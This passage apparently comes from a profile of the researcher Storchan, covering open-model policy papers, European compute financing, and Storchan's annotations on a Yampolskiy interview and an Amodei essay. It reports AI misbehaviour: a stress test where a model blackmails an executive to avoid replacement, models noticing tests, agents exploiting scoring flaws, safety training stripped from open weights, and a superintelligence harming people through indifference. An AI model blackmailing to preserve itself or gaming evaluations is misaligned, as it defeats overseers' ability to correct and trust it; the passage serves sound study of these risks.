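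Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and to set lower limits on dangerous capabilities than they would for a closed model. This answers the objection better than anything in the proceedings does. If a model could give real help with a biological weapon, honest developers' ability to filter it well would not be a reason to publish its weights.

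### The recurring authors and the end of the Mozilla.ai post

Only five people signed both Columbia papers: Camille François, Ayah Bdeir, Sayash Kapoor, Nik Marda and Storchan. At the time of the second meeting, François was an associate professor at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs. Bdeir was a senior adviser at Mozilla, where Marda was technical lead for AI governance. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and had written an essay with Arvind Narayanan arguing that safety is not a property of a model alone, an idea that recurs in both papers. Adrien Basdevant and Mark Surman, who had signed the first paper, attended the second meeting but did not sign its proceedings.

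Storchan probably had a smaller part in the second paper than in the first. Mozilla puts the working group at twelve people but marks 16 names on its list of participants, and Storchan's is not one of them. All 16 signed the proceedings, as did Storchan and three other participants. François and Ludovic Péran, a product manager, are listed first, and the other names are in roughly alphabetical order, so the order does not show how much Storchan contributed. It is unclear which parts Storchan worked on.

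The proceedings list Storchan under Mozilla, but this was out of date by June 2025, since the author note in Doan and colleagues had already described the Mozilla.ai post as a former one that February. Storchan may have left before the San Francisco meeting, since Mozilla's list of participants gives only "ML Engineer" beside Storchan's name, with no employer. The proceedings also do not distinguish Mozilla from Mozilla.ai, which Basdevant and colleagues had listed separately a year earlier.

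## Writing on European AI policy and AI risk, 2025 to 2026

In the February 2025 author note, Storchan's jobs at Mozilla.ai and JP Morgan are in the past, and the only current post is scientific director of a series on AI in Le Grand Continent. Storchan already had this title in the 2023 speaker's note, so the post overlapped with the work at Mozilla.ai and was probably never full-time. It is unclear who has employed Storchan since those two jobs ended.

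Le Grand Continent is a journal of geopolitics that publishes in French, Spanish and Italian. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques republishes some of its articles, including *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), which calls for a "non-aligned" movement of states, companies and civil society. The series "Puissances de l'IA" ("Powers of AI") mixes essays by outside writers with annotated translations of texts from the American debate. For example, Leicht (2026) argued in *L'IA ne sera pas l'abondance, mais la rareté* that AI strategies wrongly assume the best American models will always be widely available. A scientific director may well choose or check such pieces, but the arguments should be attributed to the people who signed them.

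### The price of European computing power

On 10 February 2025 the Groupe d'études géopolitiques published *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*. Storchan wrote it with Raphaël Doan, a senior civil servant and essayist, and Antoine Levy, the co-author of the 2020 visa proposal, who by then taught at UC Berkeley's business school. A day earlier President Macron had announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France. The three thought France needed about twice as much.

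Doan and colleagues argue that compute will matter to the economy of the 2030s as coal did to the Industrial Revolution. They expect AI to assist with or take over most cognitive, industrial and administrative tasks by 2030. Hospitals, power companies and armed forces could then no longer work properly if a foreign government or supplier cut off Europe's access to compute.

One objection was that AI was getting cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just shown how much a company could do with limited chips. Doan and colleagues accept that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Chip performance per dollar also doubled every two years between 2006 and 2021. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability to about a quarter each year, so one that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years.

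But the leading developers spend the savings from cheaper training on stronger models, and their training costs were rising 2.4-fold a year. They also need compute for inference (running a finished model), and newer "reasoning" models do better when they use more compute at that stage. Cheaper training therefore mostly helps countries that are content to stay behind the leaders.

Doan and colleagues measure compute in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that AI data centres need. They estimated that Europe had about 0.25 GW, or 4 to 5% of the world's AI compute. They wanted Europe's share to reach 16% by 2030, in line with its share of the world economy, and estimated that this would take 20 GW. For France alone, they proposed a minimum of 5 to 6 GW by 2028, a tenth of the projected American figure.

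They put the price of 1 GW of capacity with Nvidia's latest chips at 40 to 50 billion, giving the figure in dollars in one passage and in euros in another. Some of their totals do not follow from that price.

| Target | Cost at 40 to 50 billion per GW | Cost stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| France, 5 to 6 GW by 2028 | 200 to 300 billion | 200 to 250 billion in the summary, 250 to 300 billion in the body |
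| Europe, 20 GW by 2030 | 800 to 1,000 billion | 500 to 700 billion |

The two French totals are easy to reconcile, since 5 GW would cost 200 to 250 billion, and 5 to 6 GW at the top price would cost 250 to 300 billion. The European total is 300 billion too low at both ends. Cheaper chips do not explain the gap, because Doan and colleagues price the previous generation at 15 to 23 billion per GW, and 20 GW would then cost 300 to 460 billion.

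The 20 GW target is also doubtful, because Doan and colleagues seem to have calculated Europe's share from the wrong total. The target is about 16% of 130 GW, the paper's forecast for all the world's data centres in 2030, not just those for AI. Elsewhere they expect the United States to have 56 GW of AI capacity in 2028, or 70% of the world's, which implies a world total of 80 GW. If that total then grew by 50% a year, the rate that the chipmaker TSMC forecast for AI servers, Europe's 16% would be about 29 GW in 2030. These corrections don't change the direction of the paper's argument, but they make the cost much higher.

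To raise the money, Doan and colleagues proposed that the EU redirect unused money from its pandemic recovery plan and issue new joint bonds. Regulators would relax the rules that make it expensive for insurers and banks to invest in AI infrastructure. Savers could put unlimited amounts into tax-favoured "AI funds", and member states would align their tax credits for research. The paper's summary gives no amount for any of these sources, so it is unclear from the summary whether they would cover even the lower total. Savers would also take on considerable risk, because a data centre's equipment will look poor value within a few years if chips keep improving at the pace the paper describes.

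According to the summary, it also takes at least five years to set up a data centre in France because of red tape and slow grid connections. At that pace, a site begun in 2025 would miss the 2028 target by at least two years. The paper also recommends that the government cut the red tape and speed up grid connections.

### Dependence on American models

Even at the full price, the plan would not make Europe independent. The new data centres would run on Nvidia's chips, and Doan and colleagues themselves point out that the United States had restricted chip exports to parts of Europe.

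The United States did cut Europe off the following year, but from AI models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026 the White House sharply restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as the legal scholar Anu Bradford recounts in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), another essay in the series. European companies lost a system that many of them had begun to rely on. They have since regained access, but Fortune (2026) reports that the order quickly made AI sovereignty a higher priority for European policymakers.

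The episode supports the paper's warning about dependence better than its remedy. More data centres would have helped only if Europe had a comparable model to run in them. A strong open-weight model would meet that need, because no government can switch off weights that people have already downloaded. Storchan's work on open models therefore complements the paper on compute, although Doan and colleagues focus mainly on chips, energy and money.

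European developers still lag behind their foreign competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that models from Mistral, the French company often described as Europe's champion, could not compete with the best American systems or even with some Chinese ones. Mistral also still relied partly on American chips and cloud services, and had recently expanded its partnership with Microsoft. Data centres planned in response to the paper are unlikely to be ready yet, so this is better evidence of Europe's starting point than of how well its plans will work.

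### The notes on Roman Yampolskiy

Storchan's most direct statements about AI risk are in two annotated translations from 2026. Le Grand Continent prints the notes between the paragraphs of the translated text. Many of them only explain a term or supply a date, but some correct the speaker or take a position.

The first, *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*, came out on 2 May 2026. It translates an interview that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave to the YouTube channel Triggernometry in mid-April. Yampolskiy believes that nobody can permanently control a system more intelligent than humans, and wants developers to build specialised tools instead of superintelligence. Anthropic had just decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in the main operating systems and browsers.

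In the introduction, Storchan distinguishes two fields that French speakers easily confuse. AI safety (*sûreté*) protects people from dangerous behaviour by the model, such as deceiving its developer, or evading restrictions and then hiding the traces. AI security (*sécurité*) protects models and the systems around them from attackers and from people who would misuse them, for example to break into a bank.

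A later note places Yampolskiy "clearly" on the security side, among those who want to stop people using models for malicious purposes. This does not fit his interview. He argues there that AI agents can be dangerous without a malicious human because they decide for themselves what to do. In one of his examples, a superintelligence cools the planet to make its computers more efficient, and people die because it is indifferent to them. He also says that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally deadly whichever country built it. These are all safety concerns by Storchan's own definitions.

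Yampolskiy does have a background in security, with a thesis on protecting online casinos, and he also worries about cyberattacks and faked videos. Translation may also have caused the mistake, since the French text uses *sécurité* throughout the interview where the English speakers very probably said "safety". The distinction is useful, but Storchan's introduction, which presents the control of AI as Yampolskiy's main concern, describes him more accurately than the note does.

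### What safety tests can show

Storchan is more convincing on testing. One note describes safety tests as giving "lower bounds" on risk, not guarantees. If testers find that a model can do something dangerous, the risk is at least that great, but if they find nothing, they may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Storchan's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes noticed suspicious details in an artificial scenario and said that someone might be testing it.

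Another note discusses an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, which showed that the company would soon replace the model and that an executive was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 96% of the tests. Storchan adds that the result extended to 16 leading models from five developers.

The interviewer treats the experiment as clear proof of a survival instinct, and Yampolskiy agrees. Storchan points out that it was a stress test in an invented setting, and that the researchers had deliberately left the model few ethical options to see whether it would cause harm rather than fail. The experiment shows that models can resort to blackmail under pressure, but the 96% rate does not predict how often they would do so in ordinary use.

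This also limits the idea of a lower bound. A test can establish the minimum a model can do, but a contrived test can easily exaggerate how often the behaviour will occur.

In a June note on the Amodei essay, Storchan makes a related complaint that tests of ability usually measure an agent's average success on fixed tasks. They do not consistently record whether the agent succeeds every time, exploits flaws in the scoring, or can foresee its own failures. Companies that deploy agents need to know all three. The complaint is consistent with Storchan's earlier engineering work on the robustness of models in a bank.

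In several other notes, Storchan corrects Yampolskiy's account of the field. When Yampolskiy says that safety research only adds filters on top of a model, Storchan replies that some methods change the weights. Developers can train a model on human preferences, or have it criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Other methods try to make a model useless if someone disables its safety training, though attackers have so far overcome such defences in open-weight models with fairly few resources. Storchan also recalls that in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts after the company added three instructions to its system prompt. The incident illustrates the Columbia papers' argument that safety depends on the whole system.

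Storchan quotes Yann LeCun, a co-author of the first Columbia paper, against the idea that an intelligent system will try to take control. LeCun argues that the most intelligent people do not seek to dominate others. Storchan calls this counter-argument "interesting", but it does not address Yampolskiy's example of a planet-cooling machine, which has no wish to dominate anyone. Storchan's objection is stronger when Yampolskiy claims a near-consensus among leading scientists. The notes cite two dissenters, LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

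Storchan also wrote in May that the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four to six months. The June notes give a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and an estimate of 4.3 months since 2023 from METR, which evaluates AI models. These figures are based on tasks that agents complete half the time, so they do not show whether an agent is reliable enough to work alone.

### The notes on Dario Amodei

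On 12 June Storchan published *L'intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l'humanité* (2026), an annotated translation of a policy essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted the US government to regulate advanced AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. The government would require outside tests and could block a dangerous model. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

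Storchan comments that no single company has held the most advanced capabilities for long. The evidence in the note comes from a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No model before Mythos had completed it.

GPT-5.5's two successes support the comment, although Mythos Preview still did better. But two companies having the capability does not mean that anybody can download it yet, and a government could regulate a few companies more easily than millions of users.

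In the notes, Storchan is also sceptical of Anthropic's main stated reason for holding Mythos back, which was security. Anthropic first shared the model with organisations such as JP Morgan, Broadcom and Cisco so that they could repair critical software before similar models became public. By Anthropic's account, each partner found hundreds of serious flaws. Storchan thinks a shortage of compute probably mattered at least as much as security. He cites Anthropic's statement that it would restore Fable 5, a later model of the same class, as a standard part of its subscriptions when capacity allowed.

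That statement is decent evidence that Anthropic was short of compute in June, but we can't infer much from it about a decision on another model two months earlier. The flaws that the partners found suggest that the security reason was real. Compute may well have played a part, but the evidence doesn't support "at least as much".

### Hidden limits and open science

Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside the essay, was the first model of the Mythos class available to the public. According to Storchan, Anthropic added a safeguard to slow the spread of self-improving AI and to protect its intellectual property, since Fable may have learned from the company's private code. Classifiers detected advanced questions about machine learning and passed them to weaker models, so users got worse answers without warning.

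Researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic conceded that it had struck the wrong balance. It decided to tell users when it switched them to a weaker model, but it did not stop switching them.

Storchan argues that such secrecy "penalises open science" because the company knows something that researchers do not. This is the clearest personal defence of openness in the notes, and a strong one. A scientist who tested Fable on machine-learning problems might have published results for a different model without knowing it. Anthropic's notice largely solves that problem, but it does not help a researcher who needs the stronger model. Storchan also sees a deeper split between people who want to share AI research and people who think restrictions are legitimate because they expect AI to improve itself soon.

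The two camps agree on some things. Another note describes a June 2026 open letter supporting compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed it, as did Nathan Lambert and Sayash Kapoor, two of Storchan's co-authors on the first Columbia paper. Screening appeals to both sides because it can stop someone from obtaining the material for a biological weapon, whether their advice came from an open or a closed model.

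Storchan's sharpest note concerns the American order against Anthropic and must have been written after the essay was published on 12 June. Amodei had attached three conditions to the power to block a model: an independent assessment, a limit to the four named risks, and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Storchan, the order "tramples" on all three. It rested on oral evidence alone, concerned a flaw that all leading models share, and applied only to Anthropic. Storchan criticises how the government used its power but does not say whether governments should have that power.

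Amodei's position has since changed. Storchan wrote in June that Amodei had always rejected comparison with the "doomers" whom critics accuse of wanting to slow AI down. In the same series, Henri Taurel wrote in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026) that Amodei was calling for a slowdown for the second time in three months. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress to impose a similar slowdown on Anthropic's competitors.
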